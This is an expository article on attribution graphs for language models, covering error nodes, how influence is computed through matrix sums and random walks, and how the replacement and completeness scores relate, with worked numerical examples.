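# Replacement and completeness scores for attribution graphs

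## What is an attribution graph, and why does it contain error nodes?

An attribution graph maps how a large language model computed one output from one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model, and candidate outputs. Each edge has a number that measures how strongly one node raised or lowered another's value. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

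The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe how neural networks work internally in terms people can understand. The method's descriptions are incomplete, so some of the influence in a typical attribution graph comes from "error nodes", which hold whatever the method failed to capture. Ameisen and colleagues proposed two scores along with the graphs. The replacement score and the completeness score measure how much of the influence on the output comes from the readable parts rather than from error.

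In a simple example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, nodes for Dallas activate nodes for Texas, which combine with nodes for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas. The graph by itself is only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas nodes and activating the corresponding nodes for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

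### The model underneath

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words, word fragments, special characters) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream.

Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both add to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention pattern sets how much each position takes from itself and each earlier position, and a linear map sets what it takes. MLP layers work within a single position and pass its vector through a collection of neurons. Before a component reads the stream, the model normalizes the vector, partly by dividing it by a measure of its size. At the end, the model multiplies the residual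 stream at the last position by a matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model considers it as the next token.

Attribution graphs depend on the residual stream being a sum, which lets one split it into the contributions of everything that wrote to it.

### From neurons to features

Neurons make poor nodes for such a map because they are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, with far more units than the vectors it works on have dimensions. Only a few units are active on any one token. The units are called features, and ideally each represents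 one concept. Researchers identify that concept by looking at the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the output tokens it promotes.

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates an MLP layer. It takes the MLP's input $x$, computes feature activations $a$, and from these computes a reconstruction $\hat{y}$ of the MLP's output $y$:

$$a = f(W_{enc}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a$$

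Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a feature's encoder vector, the direction that feature responds to. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the output when active. The function $f$ sets most activations to zero. Training has to bring $\hat{y}$ close to $y$ while keeping few features active. These aims conflict, so the transcoder doesn't reproduce all of $y$. Adding features reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on the open Qwen-3 models, and its graphs still need error terms.

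In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ then sums over features from every layer up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

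This shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the PLT graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each passing the same signal to the next. The CLT graph collapsed them all into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which may well exist in the original model. CLTs also need more parameters, because every feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

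### The local replacement model

The most direct way to use a transcoder is to replace the MLPs with it and run the result as a model. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with their largest CLT, which had 10 million features, on an 18-layer research model. On prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's half the time. The average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but errors compound because each layer's error distorts the next layer's input.

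To study the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which holds for a single prompt. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators.
2. Put transcoder features in place of the neurons in every MLP.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their recorded values.
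4. At every layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back in as a constant.

The local replacement model now reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, because the constant in step 4 is $e = y - \hat{y}$, which makes the repaired output $\hat{y} + e = y$ for any $\hat{y}$. This holds even for a transcoder whose features never activate. In that case $\hat{y} = 0$ and $e = y$, so the logits are still exact, but the features explain nothing. Exact output is therefore no evidence of how much the features explain. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that the features work by the same mechanisms as the original model. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

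A graph that uses all of an MLP's own neurons as nodes has no error, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives such a graph a replacement score of 1.0, the maximum. But these neurons are dense and polysemantic, which the dictionary was meant to avoid. Replacing them with a sparse description introduces the error that error nodes represent.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and it has four types of node:

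- **Embedding nodes**, one for each token of the prompt.
- **Feature nodes**, one for each active feature at each token position.
- **Error nodes**, one for each layer and token position, holding the constant $e$ from that place.
- **Output nodes**, one for each logit under study. The software library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

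Even short prompts produce large graphs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 360 active features per token on a 36-layer model. At that rate, a 20-token prompt produces about 7,200 feature nodes, 720 error nodes and 20 embedding nodes.

An edge measures the direct effect of a source node on a target node, with no other feature in between. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$,

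$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a linear weight. To get the weight, one follows the source's decoder vectors along every route by which they can reach the target without passing through another feature. Some routes run straight down the residual stream, and others pass through attention layers on the way. One then takes the dot product of what arrives with the target's encoder vector. Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their vectors go into the calculation as they stand. For an output node, the token's column in the final matrix, minus the average column, takes the place of the encoder vector.

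Freezing is what makes this possible. With attention patterns and denominators held constant, everything between one feature and the next is linear, though the graph then gives no account of why the model attended where it did. The only nonlinearity left is $f$, inside each feature. The number that goes into $f$ is the feature's preactivation $h_t$, the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream it reads. That stream is a sum of contributions from embeddings, earlier features and earlier errors, some of which arrive by way of attention. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

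$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Every feature's preactivation is the sum of its input edges. (If the transcoder has bias terms, constants join the sum. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues and of Zhuo and colleagues have none.)

For example, suppose a Texas feature gets 0.5 from the embedding of "Dallas", 3.0 from a Dallas feature (activation 2.0 times weight 1.5), −1.0 from a feature that suppresses it, and 1.5 from error nodes. Its preactivation is the sum, 4.0, and the feature is active if that exceeds its threshold. A reader can trace the first three inputs further back, but not the input from the error nodes.

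Without error nodes, the edges into a node would not add up to its value. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already traced circuits through transcoders in much the same way. In their graphs, the incoming edges add up to a node's value only if the transcoder makes no error. They mention error nodes, an idea from earlier work on sparse autoencoders, as a way to account for the difference.

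### Why error nodes are dead ends

An error node has outgoing edges like any other source, but no incoming ones. This is because step 4 computes the error by subtracting one recorded vector from another, and has no formula for it in terms of earlier nodes. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere".

In the original model, the error has upstream causes just as the features do, because the MLP computed its whole output from the residual stream, including the part that the transcoder missed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found evidence of this in a related kind of graph, whose features come from sparse autoencoders (dictionaries that reconstruct a set of activations from those same activations). The experiment intervened on the model and then tried to reproduce the downstream change. The result was off by 0.269 on average when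 it used the exact new feature values but the old reconstruction error. When it also used the error from the intervened run, the discrepancy fell to about $10^{-13}$, which is rounding noise. The error had therefore changed in response to the intervention, and a graph that treats it as a constant cannot show this.

Researchers also can't interpret error nodes the way they interpret features. A feature is the same direction on every prompt, so a researcher can collect the texts that activate it and look for what they share. This doesn't work for an error vector, because it is specific to one position in one prompt and combines everything the dictionary missed there. Lindsey and colleagues include error nodes anyway because leaving them out would hide how incomplete the explanation is.

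Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the model may represent. The shortfall also varies a good deal with depth. Zhuo and colleagues measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the MLP's output. In a CLT with ten active features in every layer, FVU was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last. This CLT's FVU was therefore highest in the middle of the model, where Ameisen and colleagues find the more abstract features.

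Error nodes are a bigger problem on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an attempted jailbreak that asked for an office macro to steal passwords, with the letters scrambled and the capitals scattered at random. The model refused. The graph shows refusal-related features active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so it doesn't show how the model recognised a harmful request in the garbled text. This doesn't surprise Ameisen and colleagues, since the prompt is far from typical text and a CLT is likely to perform poorly on it. The problem is not limited to unusual prompts, however. In a 2025 review of the method by researchers from several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent to trace the important circuits.

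The replacement and completeness scores measure how much of the output's causal history can be traced through features and how much begins at error nodes. They take into account how much the errors contribute to the output, both directly and through the features they affect. Counting error nodes would not measure this, because before pruning a graph has one per layer and position, however good or bad the dictionary. The size of the errors is a better guide but still an indirect one, because a large error that points in a direction no later feature responds to has edges close to zero and does little harm.

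## How is influence along indirect paths computed?

Edges measure only direct effects, but most nodes also affect the output through later features. Comparing features with errors therefore requires a number for each node that measures its effect along all paths to the output. Ameisen and colleagues call this number the node's influence.

There are far too many paths to list, so we use matrix algebra to sum the influence along all of them. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, keep ten features active in each of a CLT's 36 layers. At one token position, a path from the embedding to the output can go through any of the ten features in each layer, or skip the layer. If none of the edges is zero, there are $11^{36}$ paths, or about $3 \times 10^{37}$.

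The following graph is small enough to check by hand. It has one embedding node E, two error nodes R1 and R2, two features F1 and F2, and one output logit T.

| Target | Inputs | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +3 from E, +1 from R1 | 4 | 4 |
| F2 | +6 from F1, +2 from E, −2 from R2 | 6 | 10 |
| T | +5 from F2, +2 from F1, −3 from R2 | 4 | 10 |

### From edges to shares

The first step is to write the edges as a square matrix, called the adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for every node. The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the edge from $s$ to $t$, so each row lists the edges into one node. This (target, source) indexing suits the way software builds the graph. Hanna and Ameisen run one backward pass through the model from each target node, and each pass yields one row of the matrix.

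The second step is to take absolute values, and the third is to divide each row by its sum:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

Each entry is now a share of the target's total input, and the shares of any node with inputs add up to 1. In the example, the three rows with inputs become:

| Target | E | R1 | R2 | F1 | F2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
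| F2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rows for E, R1 and R2 contain only zeros because embedding and error nodes have no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues divide each row by its sum or by $10^{-8}$, whichever is larger, so these rows stay at zero and no division by zero occurs.

The inputs must be converted to absolute values before the division. T's signed inputs add up to 4, and dividing by 4 would give "shares" of 1.25, 0.5 and −0.75. If the inputs nearly cancelled, the divisor would be close to zero and the shares would be very large. Ameisen and colleagues also allow setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, which gives different results.

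### Why raw edges give misleading products

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. For the path from E through F1 and F2 to T, that is $0.75 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.225$.

Multiplying the raw edges instead would give $3 \times 6 \times 5 = 90$, although T's inputs only add up to 4. The product is so large because the edge from F1 to F2 already includes F1's whole activation, whatever caused it. E supplied 3 of the 4 units that activated F1, so E contributes three quarters of 6, or 4.5, to F2 through F1, rather than 3 times 6. Dividing the edge from E to F1 by F1's total input gives this fraction.

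Raw products also depend on the scale of each feature, which is arbitrary. Suppose one doubles a feature's encoder vector and activation threshold, and halves its decoder vectors. Its activation doubles, but its output to the residual stream stays the same, so the replacement model computes the same thing as before. Every edge into the feature doubles while the edges out of it don't change, so every raw product through the feature doubles. Shares don't change, because the sum of the row doubles too.

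Depth causes a similar problem. Ten edges of weight 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten of weight 0.5 multiply to about 0.001, so either long or short paths would dominate the total, depending on the units. These distortions can change which error looks worse. Adding up the raw products of all paths to T, ignoring signs, gives 32 for R1 and 13 for R2. With shares, R2 has more than three times the influence of R1.

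### Adding up the paths

Squaring the matrix adds up all the paths with two edges:

$$(\hat{A}^2)_{t,s} = \sum_v \hat{A}_{t,v}\,\hat{A}_{v,s}$$

Each term in this sum is the strength of a path from $s$ to $t$ through one intermediate node $v$, and it is zero if either edge is missing. The cube does the same for paths with three edges, and so on. The influence matrix adds up all the powers:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

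$B_{t,s}$ is then the total strength of all paths from $s$ to $t$. In the example, T's row comes out as follows.

| Node | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.475 |
| R1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| R2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

F1 has a much smaller direct share of T than F2 but the same influence, because F1 also accounts for 60% of F2's input. R1 has no edge to T but has an influence of 0.125, all through F1. Ameisen and colleagues stop the series after a given number of terms to measure how much influence arrives through paths up to that length.

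The example needs only three terms because no path has four edges, so $\hat{A}^4$ is all zeros. Every attribution graph has such a limit, because edges always run from an earlier layer to a later one and a path can therefore go through at most one feature per layer. In a 36-layer model, the longest possible path has 37 edges, one into each of 36 features and one into the output, so all powers from the 38th on are zero.

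Because the series ends, a short formula gives its sum exactly. Let $K$ be the number of edges on the longest path, and let $S = I + \hat{A} + \cdots + \hat{A}^K$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying $S$ by $I - \hat{A}$ cancels everything except the first and last terms:

$$(I - \hat{A})\,S = I - \hat{A}^{K+1} = I$$

So $S$ is the inverse of $I - \hat{A}$, and since $B$ is $S$ without its first term,

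$$B = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The inverse of $I - \hat{A}$ always exists. Ordering the nodes from the earliest layer to the latest puts all the nonzero entries of $\hat{A}$ below the diagonal. $I - \hat{A}$ then has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1.

This is a special case of the Neumann series, which usually comes with a condition. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, sums paths in the same way and states the closed form for matrices whose norm is below 1. Graphs with cycles need a condition like this because influence could otherwise grow without limit as it went round a loop. Attribution graphs have no cycles, so they don't need one. They would fail the condition under one common norm, the largest row sum, because normalization makes that sum exactly 1.

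The inverse gives the influence of every node on every other node, which is useful for studying how features affect one another. In the example, E has an influence of 0.65 on F2, 0.2 directly and 0.45 through F1. Influence on the output alone can be computed with fewer operations by multiplying T's row of $\hat{A}$ by $\hat{A}$ repeatedly until the result is all zeros, then adding the original row and all the products. For a 20-token prompt on the 36-layer model, with roughly 7,950 nodes, each multiplication of a row by the matrix takes about 63 million scalar multiplications, so the whole series takes a little over 2 billion. A standard matrix inversion would take hundreds of billions.

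### Graphs with several output tokens

A graph often has more than one output node, and each has its own row in $B$. Ameisen and colleagues average these rows, weighting each token by the probability $p_t$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \frac{\sum_t p_t\, B_{t,s}}{\sum_t p_t}$$

Suppose a graph covers two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and a node has an influence of 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Its overall influence is $(0.3 + 0.02)/0.8 = 0.4$, which is closer to its influence on the more likely token.

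Dividing by $\sum_t p_t$ changes the absolute influences but not the ranking of the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues skip this division in their pruning code, so if the output nodes cover 95% of the probability, every influence comes out 5% too small. Zhuo and colleagues use only the most likely token, so they can read the influence from one row.

### Influence as a random walk

The shares in a row are never negative and add up to 1, so they can also be read as the probabilities of picking each of a node's inputs. A random walk starts at T and steps back to one of its inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. It keeps stepping back in the same way until it reaches an embedding or error node. If there are several output tokens, the walk starts at one of them, drawn in proportion to its probability. This process is a Markov chain because the probabilities for the next step depend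 only on the current node, and it is called absorbing because every walk ends at a node that it can't leave.

Imagine 1,000 such walks in the example, with each split coming out exactly as the odds predict:

1. From T, 500 walks go to F2, 200 to F1 and 300 to R2, where they stop.
2. Of the 500 at F2, 300 go on to F1, while 100 stop at E and 100 at R2.
3. F1 has now received 200 walks from T and 300 from F2. Of these 500, 375 stop at E and 125 at R1.

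Of the 1,000 walks, 475 end at E, 125 at R1 and 400 at R2, and 500 pass through each feature. These counts are the influences in the table above, multiplied by 1,000. A node's influence is the probability that a walk visits it.

The entry of $\hat{A}^k$ in row T and column $s$ is the probability that a walk starting at T is at $s$ after $k$ steps. $B$ adds these probabilities over all $k$, which gives the expected number of visits to $s$. In most Markov chains this number can be greater than 1, but an attribution graph has no cycles, so a walk visits each node at most once and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit.

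Influence therefore always lies between 0 and 1. Zhuo and colleagues note that the influences of the embedding and error nodes on a logit add up to 1, because every path back from the logit ends at one of them. The influences of features don't divide up the output this way. F1 and F2 each have an influence of 0.5, but together they don't account for the whole output, because 300 of the 1,000 walks visit both features and 300 visit neither.

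Other work on attribution uses similar procedures. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) starts with a "mass" of 1 at the logit and divides each node's mass among its inputs in proportion to edge weight, using only positive edges. It notes that the total isn't conserved when summed over nodes at different depths, for the same reason that feature influences don't add up to 1. *Playing the network backward* (2026) treats attribution to image pixels as a backward Markov process. Its walks move exactly one layer at a time and can also end in a single "cemetery" state shared by all layers. In an attribution graph, walks can skip layers, and each error node is a separate stopping point, so one can see where in the model the explanation stops.

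On long prompts, computing every feature's inputs takes a lot of compute, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build only part of the graph. They start from the output and compute inputs for the most influential nodes first, updating the influences as they go. Hanna and colleagues set a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes in circuit-tracer. A feature whose inputs nobody has computed has an empty row, so random walks stop there as they would at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues count such features as errors. If F1 were one of them, the 500 walks that reach it would end there, and E's influence would fall from 0.475 to 0.1.

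### What normalization hides

Normalization discards the size of a node's total input and the signs of its parts. Suppose F1 had received +6 from E and −2 from R1, rather than +3 and +1. Its preactivation would still be 4, and the shares would still be 0.75 and 0.25. Every influence in the graph would also stay the same, even though R1 would now lower F1's preactivation instead of raising it.

A feature's input shares also don't reflect whether its inputs cancel. A feature that gets +100 from one node and −99 from another has a preactivation of 1, and so does a feature that gets +0.5 from each of two nodes. In both cases each input has a share of about one half, but removing the first input would lower the preactivation by 100 for the first feature and by 0.5 for the second.

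For this reason, influence poorly predicts how much the output would change if a node were missing. It also ignores activation thresholds, although a feature may switch off entirely after losing a quarter of its input. Influence works better as a ranking, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it predicts the effects of removing features better than direct edges do.

### An error in the published pseudocode

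Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode for pruning multiplies in the wrong order. Let $w$ be a column vector that holds the probability of each output token and zeros for all other nodes. The weighted sum of the logit rows is $w^\top B$, or equivalently $B^\top w$, but the pseudocode computes $Bw$.

With (target, source) indexing, $Bw$ sums the influence of the logits on each node. This is zero for every node because logits have no outgoing edges. The node-pruning function then divides by the sum of these influences, which is also zero. The mistake is harder to notice in the edge-pruning function, which does the same multiplication but then sets the scores of the logit nodes to their probabilities. It therefore runs without trouble and keeps only edges that lead directly into a logit.

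The stated (target, source) indexing is correct. A comment in the code describes `A[j, i]` as the weight from i to j, the code normalizes rows, and a later line multiplies each row by the score of its target. The indexing also fits the main text, which describes an average over the rows of $B$ that belong to logits. Only the multiplication is wrong, and transposing $B$ fixes it. The published graphs presumably come from code without the mistake, since the printed pseudocode could not have produced them.

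$Bw$ would be right under the opposite convention, where rows are sources and columns are targets. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, uses that convention, so it normalizes columns and takes a node's influence from the target's column.

In their paper on circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues say that the library prunes with Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm, but they don't give the order of multiplication. Running the worked example is a quick test of this or any other implementation. The result should be 0.5 for both F1 and F2. If it is zero for every node, the multiplication is in the wrong order. If it is 1 for every node other than T, the code has normalized each node's outputs instead of its inputs.

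## What do the replacement and completeness scores measure, and how are they related?

Both scores are easiest to define with the random walks from the previous section, which start at the output and step back through the graph until they reach an embedding node or an error node. The replacement score is the share of walks that end at an embedding node. The completeness score is the share of steps across all walks that don't land on an error node.

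In the worked example, 1,000 walks take 2,000 steps in total: 1,000 from T, 500 from F2 and 500 from F1. 475 walks end at E and 525 at the error nodes R1 or R2, so the replacement score is 475/1,000 = 0.475. A walk can land on an error node only at its last step, so 525 of the 2,000 steps land on one. The other 1,475 do not, which makes the completeness score 1,475/2,000 = 0.7375.

Ameisen and colleagues present both scores as measures of sufficiency, meaning how fully a graph's readable parts account for the output. They consider the scores "softer" than running the CLT in place of the model's MLPs, a test in which a single error can ruin the result. They define the scores in words, and Zhuo and colleagues add formulas for a graph with one output token $t$.

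### The replacement score

The replacement score $R$ is the total influence of the embedding nodes $E$ on the output:

$$R = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

This is a share because the influences of all the embedding and error nodes add up to 1. In the example, E's influence is 0.475, and the two error nodes account for the other 0.525 (0.125 and 0.4).

The denominator of the replacement score includes every path to the output, wherever it starts, and each path counts in proportion to its strength. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which builds graphs from features that summarise whole turns of a conversation, describes the score as the fraction of paths from embeddings to logits that pass only through features. Taken literally, that fraction is always 100%, because error nodes have no inputs, so a path that starts at an embedding can't pass through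 one.

In the same paper's experiments, both scores rose with the length of the conversation. One explanation it suggests is that embeddings may account for a smaller share of the influence in longer contexts. If the graphs follow Ameisen and colleagues' definition, this can't explain the rise in the replacement score, because that score is the embeddings' share and a smaller share would have lowered it.

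Paths that pass through no features count towards the replacement score. An embedding can have a direct edge to the output through the residual stream and attention, so a transcoder whose features never activate can still have a replacement score above zero, even though it explains nothing about the MLPs.

If a graph has several output tokens, the score averages their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability $p_t$ and dividing the sum by $\sum_t p_t$. Without that division, a graph whose output nodes cover 95% of the probability could not score above 0.95, even with no error nodes.

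### The completeness score

The completeness score starts from the inputs of individual nodes. For every node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes from embeddings and features rather than from error nodes:

$$f_v = \sum_{u \in E \cup F} \hat{A}_{v,u}$$

where $F$ is the set of feature nodes. The completeness score $C$ is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

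$$C = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The sums run over the features and the output itself. The output needs a special rule, because no path leads from it to itself and $B_{t,t}$ is therefore zero. Zhuo and colleagues give it a weight of 1. In the example:

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
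| Total | 2 | | 1.475 |

Dividing 1.475 by 2 gives 0.7375, which matches the result from counting steps. The two methods agree because a node's weight is the probability that a walk visits it, and $f_v$ is the probability that the next step avoids the error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues say the completeness score gives more "partial credit". A path from an error node through five features to the output adds nothing to the replacement score, because it doesn't start at an embedding. But four of those five features, and the output, may still get most of their input from other features, and the completeness score counts that input.

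Completeness has another meaning in the older literature on circuit discovery. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), removing a complete circuit from the model should sharply degrade its performance on the task. Testing this requires intervening on the model, whereas the completeness score is calculated from the edges of a single graph.

### One formula links the two scores

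Both scores depend on the same 525 walks that end at error nodes. The replacement score divides their number by the number of walks, and the completeness score divides it by the number of steps. The scores can therefore differ only through the average number of steps per walk, which is the mean path length $\ell$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{\ell}$$

In the example, $\ell$ is 2,000/1,000 = 2, and $1 - 0.525/2 = 0.7375$. Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Zhuo and colleagues state this formula, but it follows from their definitions.

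Let $S_{t,v}$ be the weight of node $v$ in the completeness score. This weight is $B_{t,v}$ if $v$ is a feature and 1 if $v$ is the output.

1. Every path from an error node $r$ to the output begins with an edge from $r$ into some node $v$. Grouping the paths by that edge gives $B_{t,r} = \sum_v S_{t,v}\,\hat{A}_{v,r}$.
2. Summing over all error nodes gives $1 - R$ on the left. On the right, the error shares of $v$ add up to $1 - f_v$, so $1 - R = \sum_v S_{t,v}\,(1 - f_v)$.
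3. The definition of completeness gives $1 - C = \sum_v S_{t,v}(1 - f_v) \,/\, \sum_v S_{t,v}$. The numerator is $1 - R$. The denominator is the expected number of nodes with inputs that a walk visits. A walk takes exactly one step from each of them, so this is also the expected number of steps, $\ell$.

The formula also holds for several output tokens, if the walks start at a token drawn in proportion to its probability.

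Every path has at least one edge, so the mean path length $\ell$ is at least 1 and completeness is never lower than replacement. The two scores are equal only if every path is a single edge or the errors have no influence. Longer paths also raise the minimum completeness score. If every walk ended at an error node, so that nothing traced back to the prompt, $R$ would be zero but $C$ would be $1 - 1/\ell$, which is 0.75 for a mean path length of 4.

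### How errors build up along a path

Suppose the output depends on a chain of six features that leads back to one embedding. The output and each feature get 10% of their input from error nodes and the rest from the node before them in the chain. A walk from the output back to the embedding takes seven steps, and each step has a 10% chance of ending at an error node. Completeness is 0.90, because every node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes. Replacement is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48.

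The same calculation for chains of other lengths gives:

| Steps in the chain | Completeness | Replacement | Mean path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 7.9 |
| 37 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 9.8 |

The last row has the longest path that a 36-layer model allows. The mean path length is shorter than the chain because many walks stop early at an error node.

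Unlike replacement, completeness depends on where the errors are on the path. If all the error in the seven-step chain is a 52% share of one node's input, replacement is 0.48 wherever that node is. If the node is the output, more than half the walks end after one step, and completeness is 0.87. If it is the feature next to the embedding, every walk takes seven steps, and completeness is 0.93. The second graph should score higher, because a reader could trace most of the mechanism and would only be unsure what triggered it, while in the first graph most of the output's input is unexplained. The difference in completeness is small, though.

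Extra features can also raise completeness without explaining anything more. Suppose an output gets 70% of its input from an embedding and 30% from an error node. There is only one step, so both scores are 0.70. If we add a feature between the embedding and the output that only passes the signal on, replacement stays at 0.70, but completeness rises to 0.82 because the average now includes a node with no error in its input.

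If the new feature gets 10% of its input from an error node, replacement falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, while completeness rises to 0.78. In general, an added step lowers replacement if any of its input comes from error nodes, but it raises completeness if its error share is below the graph's current average.

### Path lengths in CLT and PLT graphs

PLT graphs contain many such relay features, like the chain of seven Copenhagen features that the CLT collapsed into a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn of "chain-breaking", where a reader can't trace the signal any further back if the dictionary lacks a feature for one link.

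To compare CLTs with PLTs, Ameisen and colleagues measure the embeddings' influence along paths up to a given length and divide it by the embeddings' total influence. They note that this total is exactly the replacement score. For one prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from an embedding to the output has 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, when each type of dictionary has 10 million features.

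For another prompt, they report both scores with dictionaries of the same size:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Mean path length from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.95 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.86 |

The two types have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. On an average step, the chance of landing on an error node is about a tenth higher with the PLTs (22%) than with the CLT (20%). The last column, $(1 - R)/(1 - C)$, which Ameisen and colleagues don't report, shows that the PLT paths are also 47% longer, so their walks have many more chances to land on an error node. Together, these differences make the total influence of the errors 0.63 with the PLTs, compared with 0.39 with the CLT.

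The path lengths from the capitals prompt give a similar result. With the replacement scores in the table, a path length of 2.3 gives the CLT a completeness score of 0.83. A path length of 3.7 gives the PLTs the same score, because their longer paths almost exactly offset their larger error influence.

This comparison is rough because the lengths and the scores come from different prompts. The lengths also cover only paths from embeddings, whereas $\ell$ includes paths from error nodes. Paths from error nodes tend to be shorter, since a walk can land on an error node at any step but usually has to go back through several layers to reach an embedding. In the worked example, paths from the embedding average 2.5 edges, paths from error nodes average 1.6, and the overall mean is 2. It is therefore unsurprising that the lengths in the table are shorter than 2.3 and 3.7.

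Larger errors shorten the mean path by ending more walks early, so path length isn't a fixed property of the dictionary type either. In the seven-step chain, doubling the error share at each node from 10% to 20% cuts the mean path length from 5.2 to 4.0. The PLTs' mean path would probably be even longer if they made fewer errors. The formula therefore splits the difference in scores into two factors without showing that they are independent.

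Zhuo and colleagues' results show the same effect among four CLTs on one model. They report scores averaged over 100 prompts. Calculated from these averages, $(1 - R)/(1 - C)$ is a mean path length that weights each prompt by its $1 - C$, and it lies between 3.8 and 4.0 for all four CLTs. With paths of about four edges, a gain in replacement should produce a gain about a quarter as large in completeness. Zhuo and colleagues' method, which shares one budget of active features among all the layers, beats a fixed budget for each layer by 0.040 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. Most of the difference in size between these two gains comes from the length of the paths.

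Two of the four CLTs rank in a different order on the two scores. The one with a fixed budget per layer has a replacement score of 0.577 and a completeness score of 0.894. Another, which sets activation thresholds after training, has scores of 0.578 and 0.889. Its replacement score is about the same but its completeness score is lower because its paths are shorter, at 3.8 edges rather than 4.0. Its paths may be shorter because it has fewer active features, 289 per token rather than 360.

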